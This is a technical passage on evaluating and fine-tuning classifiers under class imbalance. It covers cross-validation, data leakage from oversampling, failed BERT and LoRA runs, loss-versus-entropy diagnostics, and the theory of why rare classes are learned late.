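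With little data, a single test set wastes information because most of the rare cases are never used for testing. Cross-validation divides the data into *k* parts, called folds, then trains on all but one and tests on the one left out. It repeats this until each fold has been the test set once. Stratified cross-validation also gives each fold the same class proportions. If 120 cases include 20 positives, stratifying them into five folds puts 4 positives in each, while a randomly drawn fold has about a 5% chance of having one or none.

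Stratification matters most for collapsed models, because the accuracy of a model that always predicts one class equals that class's share of the fold. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, found that stratifying halved the variance in accuracy of an image model that had learned almost nothing, but made little difference for three models that had learned the task.

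Repeating the whole procedure with fresh random splits helps further. If the score from one split has variance *σ*², and the scores from any two splits have covariance *τ*, the average over *K* splits has variance

*σ*²/*K* + *τ*(*K* − 1)/*K*

More splits shrink the first term, but the second approaches *τ* because all the splits reuse the same cases. Eve and colleagues fine-tuned three language models on 1,000 restaurant and business reviews at a time and measured how much 20 splits reduced the noise from the test data. The reduction matched that of a single test set 7.4 times as large for BERT, 11.1 times for XLM-RoBERTa and 6.1 times for Qwen3-0.6B. These figures are for accuracy on five equally common ratings, so the gain for a rare class could differ.

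Retraining repeatedly on one fixed split helps much less than drawing fresh splits. In a simulation with 100 training cases and a small neural network, 20 retrainings on one split were equivalent to having a test set 2.1 times as large, while 20 fresh splits were equivalent to having one 6.7 times as large. Repeated splits also reveal occasional failures. With 3,000 training reviews, XLM-RoBERTa beat BERT on most single splits but had a lower average because a few of its runs went very badly.

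With only 4 positives per fold, F1 varies widely between folds, so it is better to pool the predictions from all five folds and compute F1 once. Repeating cross-validation does not add new patients, as Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) point out in *Model validation in machine learning*. After ten repetitions there are still only 20 positives, so an interval calculated as if there were 200 will be far too narrow.

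### Keeping related cases on one side of the split

Leakage occurs when information from the test cases reaches the training process. This often happens when one person's records appear in both the training and test sets, since a model can learn that person's habits of speech in training and those habits also appear in the test set. If the model will be used on people who are not in the dataset, all of one person's records must go in the same set. Near-copies from other sources must also be kept together. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of reading data from cheque images, kept all images with the same payee, amount and date together.

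Anglin simulated test sets with about 30 texts per person and a true score of 0.90. A confidence interval that treated the texts as independent contained the true score only about 65% of the time. A bootstrap should therefore draw people first, then texts within each person.

Researchers also create leakage when they duplicate rare cases to balance the classes before splitting the data. For example, a dataset of 10 positives and 90 negatives can be balanced by including each positive nine times. If 20% of the balanced data is then set aside at random for testing, the chance that a positive in the test set has no copy in the training set is about one in a million. A useless model that answers "positive" only when an input exactly matches a positive from its training data would therefore almost certainly identify every positive in the test set.

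| | Duplicate, then split | Split, then duplicate in the training part |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 36, about 18 positive | 20, of which 2 positive |
| Positives found | All | None |
| Accuracy | 100% | 90% |
| F1 on positives | 1.00 | 0 |

This model always gives the majority answer on new cases, yet it gets a perfect score under the faulty procedure. Synthetic cases cause a milder form of the same problem. SMOTE, a popular method, creates new rare cases by interpolating between existing ones, so a synthetic training case can closely resemble a test case. *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* demonstrated this in 2020 with a case study of preterm-birth prediction. According to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), near-perfect scores in more than 20 studies of preterm birth fell sharply once researchers split the data before creating synthetic cases. The same survey found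 that only 34 of 71 papers proposing SMOTE methods stated that resampling was limited to the training data.

The safe order is to split the data first, then duplicate, paraphrase or synthesise minority examples within each training fold, and leave the test fold with its natural class proportions.

### The best of many configurations

Developers typically try many learning rates, prompts and thresholds and keep whichever does best on a development set, which is data reserved for such choices. The best score is then too high because it partly reflects luck. Suppose 20 configurations all have a true recall of 0.67 and the development set holds 12 positives. If their errors were independent, there would be a 67% chance that at least one found 11 or more, giving a measured recall of at least 0.92. With 120 positives, the best of the 20 would typically show about 0.75. Real configurations tend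 to miss the same cases, which makes the bias smaller. Choosing the best random seed also inflates the score.

Kang and colleagues tried 66 ways of weighting three models, each with 19 thresholds, on a development set of 33 people, 12 of whom were depressed. The best of these 1,254 combinations scored 0.804 on that set and 0.669 on the test set. Picking the best of so many combinations probably explains only part of the drop, since a version that weighted the two useful models equally also fell, from 0.738 to 0.650. That version still used a tuned threshold, and the test participants may have been harder to classify.

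Nested cross-validation removes this bias by repeating the selection inside every training fold. An outer loop sets aside a test fold, an inner cross-validation on the remaining data picks a configuration, and the outer fold scores the result. With *K*ₒ outer folds, *K*ᵢ inner folds and *C* configurations, the number of training runs is

*K*ₒ × (*K*ᵢ × *C* + 1)

Nested cross-validation with five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 configurations takes 505 training runs, and choosing and training a final model on all the data takes another 101. Using a single inner validation split cuts the 505 to 105. Baygin and colleagues note that nesting adds little if the developer fixed the configuration in advance and has a large untouched test set. With 20 positives in total, each inner validation fold has about three, so nesting does not make the choice of configuration reliable.

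### When a gain is too uncertain to interpret

*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) disregards any gain smaller than twice the standard deviation across seeds. This threshold is useful, but some of the paper's standard deviations come from only two runs, and varying only the seed leaves out the effect of the split. A stricter rule treats a gain over the baseline as too uncertain to interpret if the 95% interval for the paired difference includes zero, or if the gain is less than twice the standard deviation across about ten runs that vary both the seed and the split.

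The accuracy of the best threat-level model fails this rule. The model classified about 10 more of the 486 events correctly than the constant answer "Low" did. With that lead, McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.05 only if the two differ in correctness on at most 20 events. The model would then have at most 15 correct answers on Medium and High events, and its macro-F1 would be at most 0.44. Its actual macro-F1 was 0.574, so the two must have differed on many more events, and a lead of 10 could easily be chance.

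## Ruling out a failed training run

A failed training run, like collapse, can leave a classifier that gives the majority answer to every input, but the two problems need different fixes. Rebalancing the data won't fix a bad learning rate, and a developer who mistakes a failed run for collapse may give up on a task that the model would have learned with another seed. Checking the training loss is usually the quickest way to tell which has happened.

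### What went wrong in BERT

The larger version of BERT was known to be unreliable to fine-tune. Mosbach and colleagues studied the problem most closely on RTE, a set of about 2,500 sentence pairs where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other. They counted a run as failed if its accuracy was at or below the majority-class baseline, which is 53% on RTE. With the usual settings, 25 runs that differed only in their random seed averaged 50.9%, although the best reached 67.5%.

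In the failed runs, the training loss stayed close to ln 2, or 0.69. This is the loss of a model that gives each of two classes a probability of 50% for every input. The models had not fitted their training examples, so overfitting cannot explain the failures.

The gradient, which determines how each weight changes, passes backwards from the output through the network's layers. In a failed run, it stayed large near the output but almost vanished in the lower layers. In a successful run, the gradients in the lower layers were also small for about the first 70 steps, then grew until they were nearly 100 times as large as in the failed run.

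The top layers of the failed models changed enough to damage the models' original ability to predict hidden words. Earlier researchers had blamed the instability on this loss, known as catastrophic forgetting. Mosbach and colleagues restored the ability by resetting roughly the top 10 of 24 layers to their pre-trained weights. They concluded that the optimisation failure caused the forgetting, since the models had lost this ability without learning the fine-tuning task.

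### Few examples or few steps

The most common explanation for failed runs was that the datasets were too small. To test this, Mosbach and colleagues drew 1,000 training examples from each of three datasets and trained 25 models on each sample. With three epochs, or passes over the data, many more runs failed than on the full datasets. When they trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps (weight updates) as on the full dataset, no runs failed on two of the datasets and only one failed on the third.

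A further check on SciTail, a set of science questions, shows how large the effect can be:

| Training data | Epochs | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set, about 23,600 examples | 3 | 95.1% | 0.4 |
| 1,000 examples | 3 | 69.8% | 17.9 |
| 1,000 examples | 71 | 87.5% | 0.9 |

The extra steps made training reliable, but they did not make up for the missing data, and accuracy remained more than seven points lower.

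The small helpline model may also have collapsed because it was trained for too few steps. It did slightly better after ten passes over the data than after three, and at a batch size of 16, three passes over its 237 calls would be only 45 steps.

### The remedy for BERT

Part of the trouble came from the optimiser. Adam, the standard choice, sets the size of each update from running averages of the gradient and of its square. Both averages start at zero, so they are too low at first, and the original algorithm corrects for this. The version that Devlin and colleagues used for BERT left the correction out. It amounts to replacing the learning rate *α* at step *t* with

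*α*ₜ = *α* × √(1 − *β*₂ᵗ) / (1 − *β*₁ᵗ)

where *β*₁ is usually 0.9 and *β*₂ is 0.999. The multiplier is 0.32 at step 1, 0.15 at step 10, 0.31 at step 100 and 0.80 at step 1,000. Without it, the tenth update is more than six times too large and the hundredth more than three times. A long run has plenty of later steps in which to recover, but a run on a small dataset may end before the error has faded.

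Mosbach and colleagues recommended this recipe:

1. Use Adam with bias correction.
2. Set the peak learning rate to 2 × 10⁻⁵.
3. Warm up by raising the rate from zero in a straight line over the first 10% of steps, then lower it in a straight line back to zero.
4. Train for 20 epochs, until the training loss is almost zero.

Mean accuracy on RTE rose from 50.9% to 67.3%. On the grammaticality task CoLA, the standard deviation of the Matthews correlation across seeds fell from 0.256 to 0.018. The usual settings already included the same learning rate and warm-up, so the improvement came from the bias correction and the longer training. Held-out accuracy did not drop even when the training loss fell to 0.00001.

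Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) independently reached much the same conclusions in *Revisiting Few-Sample BERT Fine-Tuning*. Without bias correction, 24 of their 50 runs on RTE scored below 55%. In their set-up, three epochs on 1,000 examples came to only 96 steps. As another remedy, they replaced the pre-trained weights in the top few layers with random ones. On 1,000 examples from MNLI, a three-class task similar to RTE, this raised accuracy after three epochs from 52.2% to 66.4%. Longer training alone gave 67.5%, and the two together 68.8%, so their benefits largely overlap. They recommended trying 5 or 10 seeds, because picking the best of many more began to overfit the validation data.

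The missing correction is now mostly of historical interest, since PyTorch's standard Adam includes it. Short runs remain a risk with any optimiser.

### Comparing the loss with the label entropy

A failed run on RTE stays near ln 2 because its two classes are almost equally common. With skewed labels, the level to watch for is lower. If a model gives the same probabilities for every input, its average loss cannot fall below the entropy of the training labels,

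*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is the share of examples in class *k*. The unit is the nat, which simply means that the logarithm is natural.

| Training labels | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|
| Two equal classes | 0.693 |
| 77 of one class, 30 of the other | 0.593 |
| 90% of one class, 10% of the other | 0.325 |
| Threat reports (774 Low, 251 Medium, 111 High) | 0.822 |

On 90/10 data, a model with a new two-class head starts with a loss of around 0.69. Early in training, the model often learns how common each class is, which alone can lower the loss to 0.325. If the loss then stays there, the model has learned nothing from the input, even though the drop looks like good progress on a chart.

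| Training loss at the end | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Well above the entropy | Unstable training, often because the learning rate is too high |
| At the entropy | The model has learned only the class frequencies |
| Clearly below the entropy | The model uses its input, though perhaps through a shortcut or by memorising examples |
| Near zero, with poor minority scores on test data | Training worked, so the cause is more likely overfitting, a shortcut or a fault in the evaluation |

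A model can have a loss well below the entropy of the labels and still predict the majority class every time. Suppose 10% of the cases are positive, and the model assigns a 30% probability of being positive to each positive case and 8% to each negative one. At the usual 50% threshold, it never predicts the positive class. Its loss is only 0.195, compared with a label entropy of 0.325, because it gives every positive case a higher probability than every negative one. Lowering the threshold would fix the predictions without retraining.

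The comparison needs the average loss over the whole training set, with dropout (the random switching-off of units during training) disabled. The loss on single batches varies too much. For a constant model on 90/10 data, a batch of 16 has a loss of 0.11 if it contains no positives and 0.65 if it contains four. Class weights also change the reference value. If they give two classes equal total weight, a constant model's weighted average loss levels off at 0.693, whatever the original proportions.

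A loss stuck at the entropy can also mean that the labels have no learnable connection with the text, or that a bug keeps the text from reaching the model. A useful check is to train on about 20 examples from both classes. A large pre-trained model should be able to memorise them, so if the loss does not approach zero, the settings or the code are probably at fault. If the loss does approach zero, the next step is to try more steps, a lower learning rate and several seeds on the full dataset.

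The training loss would also help explain the partial collapse of the threat-level models, which Wang and colleagues attributed to overfitting. A loss near zero would support their explanation, while one near 0.822 would mean the models had barely used the reports.

### Learning rates at which LoRA fails

Models fine-tuned with LoRA can also end at the majority-class baseline. In *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?*, Uddin, Farazi and colleagues (2026) trained RoBERTa-large on 17 datasets with 512 to 8,192 labeled examples, using both LoRA (at learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³) and full fine-tuning (at 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁵). They counted a run as collapsed if its best accuracy on development data was within one point of the majority share. By this measure, 20 of 264 LoRA runs and 4 of 264 full fine-tuning runs collapsed.

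Choosing the better rate for each seed left one collapsed LoRA model out of 132, and that one had trained on more than 7,000 examples. In a separate experiment with only 16 labels per class but 1,000 training steps, none of the reported models collapsed. Both results fit the earlier finding that a small dataset alone does not make a run fail.

Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, measured the effect of the learning rate. They trained a model with 400 million parameters to label 29,095 prompts as safe or unsafe, with five seeds at each rate. Their metric was balanced accuracy, for which chance is 50%.

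| LoRA learning rate | Mean balanced accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 86.3% | 1.0 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 86.9% | 0.8 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 86.2% | 0.8 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 83.6% | 1.6 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 80.5% | 1.1 |
| 10⁻³ | 68.0% | 11.8 |

Full fine-tuning was less sensitive. Its accuracy was still 83.2% at 10⁻⁴, five times the rate they had originally planned to use.

In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 5,000 examples of customers' text-writing tasks. They found that a learning rate of 10⁻³ was close to ideal. Of their 1,008 runs, 38 failed to improve on the untuned model. All 38 used LoRA at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻³, making up about a quarter of the runs at that rate.

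The two studies scaled their adapters differently, which may explain much of the disagreement. Alderete and colleagues multiplied the output of the LoRA matrices by 16, while O'Neill and colleagues' settings imply a multiplier of 0.5 under the standard formula. A learning rate copied from another project can therefore be far too high if the scaling differs.

The learning-rate schedule also matters. Alderete and colleagues kept the rate constant and used no warm-up, whereas O'Neill and colleagues normally lowered it during training. When O'Neill and colleagues tried a constant rate of 3 × 10⁻³ on an 8-billion-parameter model, the validation loss ended 1.7 to 5.0 nats above its lowest point. *Beyond Zero Initialization*, a 2025 analysis, gives some theoretical support for caution about the learning rate. It found that stable LoRA training places tighter limits on the learning rate than on the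 starting weights.

In these high-rate failures, the loss can rise sharply instead of staying flat as it does in BERT's. It is unclear whether gradients also vanish in the lower layers when a LoRA run ends at the baseline. The longer training that helped BERT may not suit large models. O'Neill and colleagues found that validation loss on their text-writing tasks began to worsen after about two epochs, so tuning the number of steps is safer than copying BERT's 20 epochs.

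Failures can also be sporadic. In *Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?* (2026), one of eight runs of a LoRA variant on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model ended with a training loss of 1.65, against about 0.02 for the others, and scored 0%. A rerun with the same seed and learning rate scored 75.6%. Because a fixed seed does not always reproduce a failure, one successful run after a change of settings does not prove that the change fixed the problem.

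### Problems with generated labels

When a language model writes its label as text, a developer must either restrict what the model can write or extract the label from its reply (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2025, *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*). If the extraction code treats every unreadable reply as "no", a model that has not learned the answer format will look as if it has collapsed.

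Successful training can make unreadable replies very rare. Alderete and colleagues estimated that fewer than 0.07% of their trained models' replies were unreadable. An untuned 8-billion-parameter model gave no usable label for 2.6% of the main test prompts and 12.1% of a set of forum prompts. Generating the label instead of using a classification head changed accuracy by no more than a point. Their training set was large, though, and a few hundred examples may not teach the format as well.

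*VRLLM* (2026) avoids unreadable replies by comparing only the scores of the two label tokens, "0" and "1". If these scores are *z*₀ and *z*₁, the probability of the positive class is

*P*(1) = e^*z*₁ / (e^*z*₀ + e^*z*₁)

This works only if the code reads the right tokens. A token can be shorter than a word. In the models Alderete and colleagues used, "Safe" is one token but "Unsafe" is two, so they switched to lowercase labels, which are one token each. Their code checked before every run that each label was a single token.

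The entropy comparison is also harder when the model generates the label as text. Alderete and colleagues trained their models to produce the label and then an end marker. If the software averages the loss over both tokens and the model predicts the marker perfectly, the plateau for 90/10 labels falls from 0.325 to 0.163. When the researchers added a one-sentence reason, the target grew to 37 tokens on average, so the label's loss would barely affect the mean. Logging the loss on the label token separately avoids this problem.

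Some set-up faults produce no error message. Alderete and colleagues found that the LoRA software reports an error only if none of the listed layer names match the model, so a partly wrong list can leave many layers untrained. In one of their experiments, most of a new classification head stayed at its random starting values, and they had to repeat the runs.

A model can also predict only one class because it was saved incorrectly. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Why Is My Fine-Tuned RoBERTa (Text classification) Model Only Predicting One Category/Class?*, a user reported 99.97% accuracy on 199 categories, but the reloaded model put every text in the first category. The likely cause was that the saved LoRA file contained no weights, though the thread ended without a confirmed fix. The reported accuracy was also doubtful, because the user's code had duplicated rare examples before splitting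 the data. Comparing a few predictions from before saving and after reloading would have exposed the saving problem.

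## Why training learns the common class first

A model may predict only the common class even when its optimisation is working normally. Neural networks tend to learn how often each label occurs before they learn which inputs go with it. On imbalanced data, a model at that stage predicts the majority class for every input. Most models get past this stage if training continues, but three epochs on a few hundred examples may not be enough.

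### The optimal constant solution

Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, studied this first stage. During it, a network's outputs approach the optimal constant solution, the single output, the same for every input, that gives the lowest average loss:

*ŷ*ₒ = argmin over *ŷ* of (1/*N*) Σ *L*(*ŷ*, *y*ᵢ)

Here *L* is the loss and *y*ᵢ is the label of example *i* out of *N*. For squared error the solution is the average label, and for cross-entropy it is the class frequencies. If 90% of the labels are "negative", the model gives "negative" a probability of 90% for every input, and its cross-entropy loss equals the label entropy. The model therefore always answers "negative", even though its probabilities are right on average.

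One cause is the bias term, a trainable number that a layer adds to its output regardless of the input. Suppose a model starts by giving every input a probability *p* = 0.5 of being positive, and 10 of its 100 training examples are positive. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the output bias is the average of *p* − *y*, where *y* is 1 for positives and 0 for negatives. The 90 negatives contribute 0.5 each and the 10 positives −0.5 each, so the average is 0.4, which pushes the model strongly towards predicting "negative". The gradient reaches zero only when *p* falls to 0.1.

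From there the model can improve only by using its input. For the output weight on a feature, the size of the gradient is then

*π*(1 − *π*) × |*μ*₁ − *μ*₀|

where *π* is the share of positives, and *μ*₁ and *μ*₀ are the feature's averages among positives and negatives. The factor *π*(1 − *π*) is 0.25 for balanced classes, 0.09 with 10% positives and about 0.01 with 1%. The same useful feature therefore has about a third of its balanced effect in the second case and a twenty-fifth in the third. Imbalance both strengthens the initial push towards the common class and slows the learning that follows.

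Rubruck and colleagues proved a more general result for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no non-linear functions between them. These networks learn patterns that link inputs to labels. Each pattern's singular value measures its strength, and stronger patterns are learned faster. A bias acts like an extra input that always equals 1, which strengthens the pattern linking the average input to the average label. Under certain symmetry conditions on the data, this pattern is the strongest, so the network learns it first.

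Removing the bias terms does not always prevent this. Rubruck and colleagues trained image networks without biases on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the outputs still moved towards the optimal constant solution. Images of different digits overlap, and a network can use the overlap in place of a bias. When the researchers put each digit class in its own region of a larger image, so that they no longer overlapped, the outputs stopped moving towards the constant solution early in training. Fine-tuning prompts usually repeat the same instruction in every example, so a language model probably has plenty of shared input to use in the same way.

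### The initial drop in minority recall

The same early stage can make a model worse on the rare class than it was before training. Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2023), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, explained this by splitting the gradient into one part from each class. Let *α* be the angle between the two parts, and let *C* be the length of the majority part divided by the length of the minority part. A small step of gradient descent lowers the minority loss only if

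1 + *C* cos *α* > 0

Early in training, *C* is roughly the imbalance ratio. At a ratio of 60, the minority loss rises if the angle exceeds about 91°, and at a ratio of 9 the threshold is about 96°. Such angles are likely at the start because the two classes push the output bias in exactly opposite directions. The average loss still falls because the drop in majority loss outweighs the rise in minority loss.

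Francazi and colleagues tested this on a two-class dataset with 60 majority examples for every minority example, using the whole dataset for each gradient step. Within the first epoch, recall rose to 1 on the majority class and fell to 0 on the minority class. After about 200 epochs, the model had not started to learn the minority class. A variant of the training method that gave both classes' gradients equal length avoided the drop in minority recall.

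Small batches also make the rare class harder to learn. If 10% of the data is positive, a batch of 16 contains 1.6 positives on average, and 19% of batches contain none. A gradient from one or two examples often points well away from the direction that would help the class as a whole. This is why equal gradient lengths did not prevent the drop when Francazi and colleagues used small batches.

The drop in minority recall is common in practice. In *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026) trained small networks from scratch on 30 imbalanced two-class datasets. Majority recall on the training data reached at least 99% within three epochs. On most of the datasets, minority recall fell to 0% before it began to rise.

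The imbalance ratio did not always predict whether minority recall would collapse early in training. On a network-intrusion dataset with a ratio of 110, the model learned both classes equally fast because they were almost completely separate. On a protein dataset with a similar ratio but about 1,290 minority examples, the model learned the minority class more slowly but avoided the early collapse. Minority recall did fall to zero on a bacterial dataset with a ratio of only 36, which had just 7 minority examples.

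Batch size may explain why the number of minority examples mattered. Mustapha and colleagues set each batch to between 1/32 and 1/100 of the dataset. At those sizes, a batch from the protein data would hold at least ten minority examples, while most batches from the bacterial data would hold none.

The networks eventually fitted nearly all their training examples, but recall on test data was generally still lower for the minority class than for the majority class. More training can therefore end the early stage without producing a good classifier, because the model may memorise the few minority examples.

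### The order in which a model separates several classes

When a dataset has several common and several rare classes, a model has more than one distinction to learn. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, worked out the order in which a simplified network learns them. They let training adjust each example's final internal vector freely, instead of having the network compute it from the input. They also used squared error and assumed very small starting values.

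In this model, the labels alone determine the order of learning. The researchers wrote them as a matrix with one row per class and one column per example, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, then subtracted each column's average. If half the classes are common and half are rare, and *R* is the imbalance ratio, this centred matrix has only three distinct non-zero singular values. Each corresponds to one kind of distinction. If the singular value is *σ*, the learned fraction of that distinction at time *t* is

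*a*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*σ*e^(2*δ*) − 1) e^(−2*σt*))

where e^(−*δ*) is the size of the starting values. The fraction stays near zero for a while, then rises quickly and levels off at 1. The rise comes at a time of about *δ*/*σ*, so halving the singular value doubles the wait.

| Distinction | Singular value (one example per rare class) | Relative learning time | Relative time at *R* = 10 | Step reached in the MNIST run |
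|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common classes from each other | √*R* | 1/√*R* | 0.32 | 40 |
| Common classes from rare ones | √((*R* + 1)/2) | 1/√((*R* + 1)/2) | 0.43 | 150 |
| Rare classes from each other | 1 | 1 | 1 | 183 |

The last distinction takes √*R* times as long to learn as the first, or about 3 times as long at a ratio of 10 and 10 times at a ratio of 100.

The last column comes from an experiment in which Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a small image network on four MNIST digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. The network learned the distinctions in the predicted order, but the second took almost 4 times as long as the first, rather than the predicted 1.3 times. The theory covers squared error and plain gradient descent, while the experiment used cross-entropy and the Adam optimiser, which may account for some of the difference. The timing also depended on which digits were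 rare.

A developer could easily stop this run too early. The 220 images made about four batches per epoch, so step 40 came after 10 epochs and step 183 after about 46. Stopping after 10 epochs would leave a model that could tell the two common digits apart but assigned the rare digits to the common classes. When the loss gave more weight to rare classes, the network made balanced progress on all four digits by step 70.

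A two-class task has only one distinction to learn, so Zhao and Thrampoulidis' model has no order of learning for it. If the rare class lags in such a task, the lag has to come from the label frequencies and competing gradients described above.

The same calculation also does not explain why the fine-tuned models in Wang and colleagues' study of threat reports answered Low over 90% of the time. For the study's class sizes, it gives singular values of about 24 for separating Low from the other levels and 13 for separating Medium from High, so the second distinction should take about 1.8 times as long to learn as the first. But even a model that had learned only the first would recognise most Medium and High reports as not Low.

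### How long the rare class takes to catch up

In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) studied the delay through the geometry of the loss. They split the total loss into majority and minority parts, and called a model "stereotypical" if the gradient of the majority part is zero at the model's parameters. In a two-class task where the minority is a whole class, the majority part favours a model that always predicts the common class.

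The researchers proved that if the minority part is small enough and the curvature of the loss meets certain conditions, there is a solution of the full loss close to every stereotypical solution. Almost everywhere else, a step that lowers the total loss also lowers the majority loss. Training can therefore take a model most of the way to a good solution while teaching it little about the minority. The remaining distance is short, but training covers it slowly because the gradients there are tiny.

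Bachoc and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on images, where the minority made up about 3% of the data. They first trained a network on the majority alone, then continued training on all the data. The second stage changed the weights by only 0.6% of their overall size, but took 469 epochs.

They also measured the delay in ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Nine classes each kept all 5,000 training images, and one lost some of its images. The delay is how much longer accuracy on the rare class took to reach 90% than overall accuracy did, as a percentage of the time overall accuracy took. The table gives results for ResNet-18, a widely used image network, next to a calculation from Zhao and Thrampoulidis' theory.

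| Images in the rare class | Imbalance ratio | Measured extra training | Calculated extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 292% | 203% |
| 500 | 10 | 164% | 129% |
| 1,500 | 3.3 | 113% | 64% |
| 4,000 | 1.25 | 0% | 10% |

With nine common classes and one rare class, the slowest distinction takes √(10*R*/(*R* + 9)) times as long to learn as the fastest, so the extra time levels off at 216%, however rare the class becomes. The √*R* rule does not apply here because it concerns telling several rare classes apart. The measured delay is mostly longer than calculated, but it also grows much more slowly than the imbalance ratio. Francazi and colleagues expected the time needed to learn the minority class to grow in proportion to that ratio. These figures do not fit that expectation, although the argument behind it was mainly about two classes.

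The agreement is limited because the delay also depends on the network. At a ratio of 100, the delay ranged from 145% for the largest network to 450% for the smallest.

Early stopping is risky because overall accuracy barely reflects this delay. In another experiment on the data with a 3% minority, one run lasted 100 epochs because it stopped when overall training accuracy passed 99%, while another took 140 epochs to reach 99% accuracy on the minority. Bachoc and colleagues therefore recommend longer training and larger networks, but they warn that very large networks can pick up spurious correlations.

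Short runs on small datasets carry the same risk, which may be what happened with the small helpline model. Lowering the learning rate to zero over such a run can have the same effect as stopping early, because the last steps hardly change the model.

### Whether the optimiser makes a difference

Plain gradient descent multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate, so weights with small gradients change slowly. Adam partly corrects for this by scaling each weight's update separately. In a task with many classes, this should help the output weights of a rare class, whose gradients are usually small. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) links Adam's advantage to data in which a few classes are very common and many are rare. Language modelling data fits this pattern because each possible next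 word or word piece is a class.

This benefit may not extend to a two-class head. With softmax and cross-entropy, the gradients for the two classes' output weights are equal in size and opposite in sign. Adam therefore scales the updates to both sets of weights equally and cannot give the rare class's weights larger updates.

Adam does not remove the lag. Mustapha and colleagues used it in every run in which minority recall fell to zero, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis used it in their MNIST experiment. In preliminary tests with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, Bachoc and colleagues found that the minority still needed a comparable relative increase in training.

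### Minority Collapse

Minority Collapse is a different failure from majority-class collapse, despite the similar name. In it, the rows of the classification head for several rare classes become identical. The model then gives those classes the same probability for any input, so it cannot tell them apart. Fang, He and colleagues predicted this from theory and then found it in trained networks (*Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, 2021).

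Fang and colleagues also treated each example's final internal vector as freely adjustable, but they limited the vectors' average size and studied the end of long training. With ten balanced classes, the best solution spreads the classes' output vectors evenly, about 96° apart. As the imbalance ratio grows, the angles between the rare classes' vectors shrink, reaching zero beyond a threshold. This happens because the common classes dominate the average loss, so the best solution keeps their vectors apart at the expense of the rare classes' vectors.

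The threshold depends on the numbers of common and rare classes and on the size limits. These limits stand in for weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Stronger weight decay made the collapse appear at a lower ratio. Fang and colleagues found the threshold by solving the model numerically. Their proof covers only the case where the ratio goes to infinity.

In real networks the threshold can be very high. With seven common and three rare classes, the rare classes' vectors in ResNet-18 merged at a ratio of 5,000 on CIFAR-10 and 3,000 on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, which left one or two training images in each rare class. Even at a lower ratio of 1,000, with six images per rare class, test accuracy on the rare classes in one FashionMNIST experiment was between 6% and 34%, depending on the network and the number of common classes.

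Minority Collapse requires at least two rare classes, so it cannot explain why a yes-or-no classifier always predicts "no". A model with Minority Collapse may still separate rare cases from common ones. Minority Collapse is also unlikely to explain the errors of Han and colleagues' disaster-tweet classifier, which did well on its rarest class.

Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*, applied the idea to fine-tuning by treating classes missing from the new data as infinitely rare. They trained an image network on half the classes in a dataset, then fine-tuned it on the other half. Training accuracy on the first half quickly fell to zero. This fits the theory, but accuracy would also fall to zero if the network stopped predicting the missing classes, even if the output vectors for those classes remained distinct.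 The experiment also tested how a network forgets old classes, not how it learns rare ones.

### What carries over to fine-tuning

The exact learning times probably do not apply to fine-tuning. The long waits in Zhao and Thrampoulidis' formula come from tiny starting values, whereas a pre-trained model starts with large weights and internal vectors that may already separate the classes. LoRA does not recreate the theory's conditions either, because only one of its two matrices starts at zero, so their product can begin to change at the first step. Minority Collapse may also be less likely in a model that answers with label words, because these words already have different output vectors. If LoRA leaves the output layer frozen, those vectors cannot merge.

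The effect of label frequencies should carry over to fine-tuning, because it does not depend on where the features came from. Imbalanced data still push a new classification head more strongly towards the common class. Francazi and colleagues' condition on the two gradients does not require small starting weights either. How long the early stage lasts will depend on how well the pre-trained features separate the rare class. If they separate it clearly, the model may show no initial drop, like the one trained on the network-intrusion data.

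A language model that generates its label can also start with a strong bias towards certain labels. The threat-level models favoured Medium and High before fine-tuning, but mostly output Low after training on the imbalanced data. This shift is consistent with learning the label frequencies, but Wang and colleagues did not report how the outputs changed during training.

*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) gives some direct evidence that pre-training helps rare classes. The paper compares image networks that started from random weights with networks pre-trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Both kinds were trained on imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 20 times as many images in the largest class as in the smallest. The table shows test error for the middle of the paper's seven class distributions,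 where "rare classes" means those of below-average size.

| Dataset | Starting weights | Error on all classes | Error on rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 20.3% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pre-trained | 8.0% | 9.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Random | 58.7% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Pre-trained | 36.4% | 42.3% |

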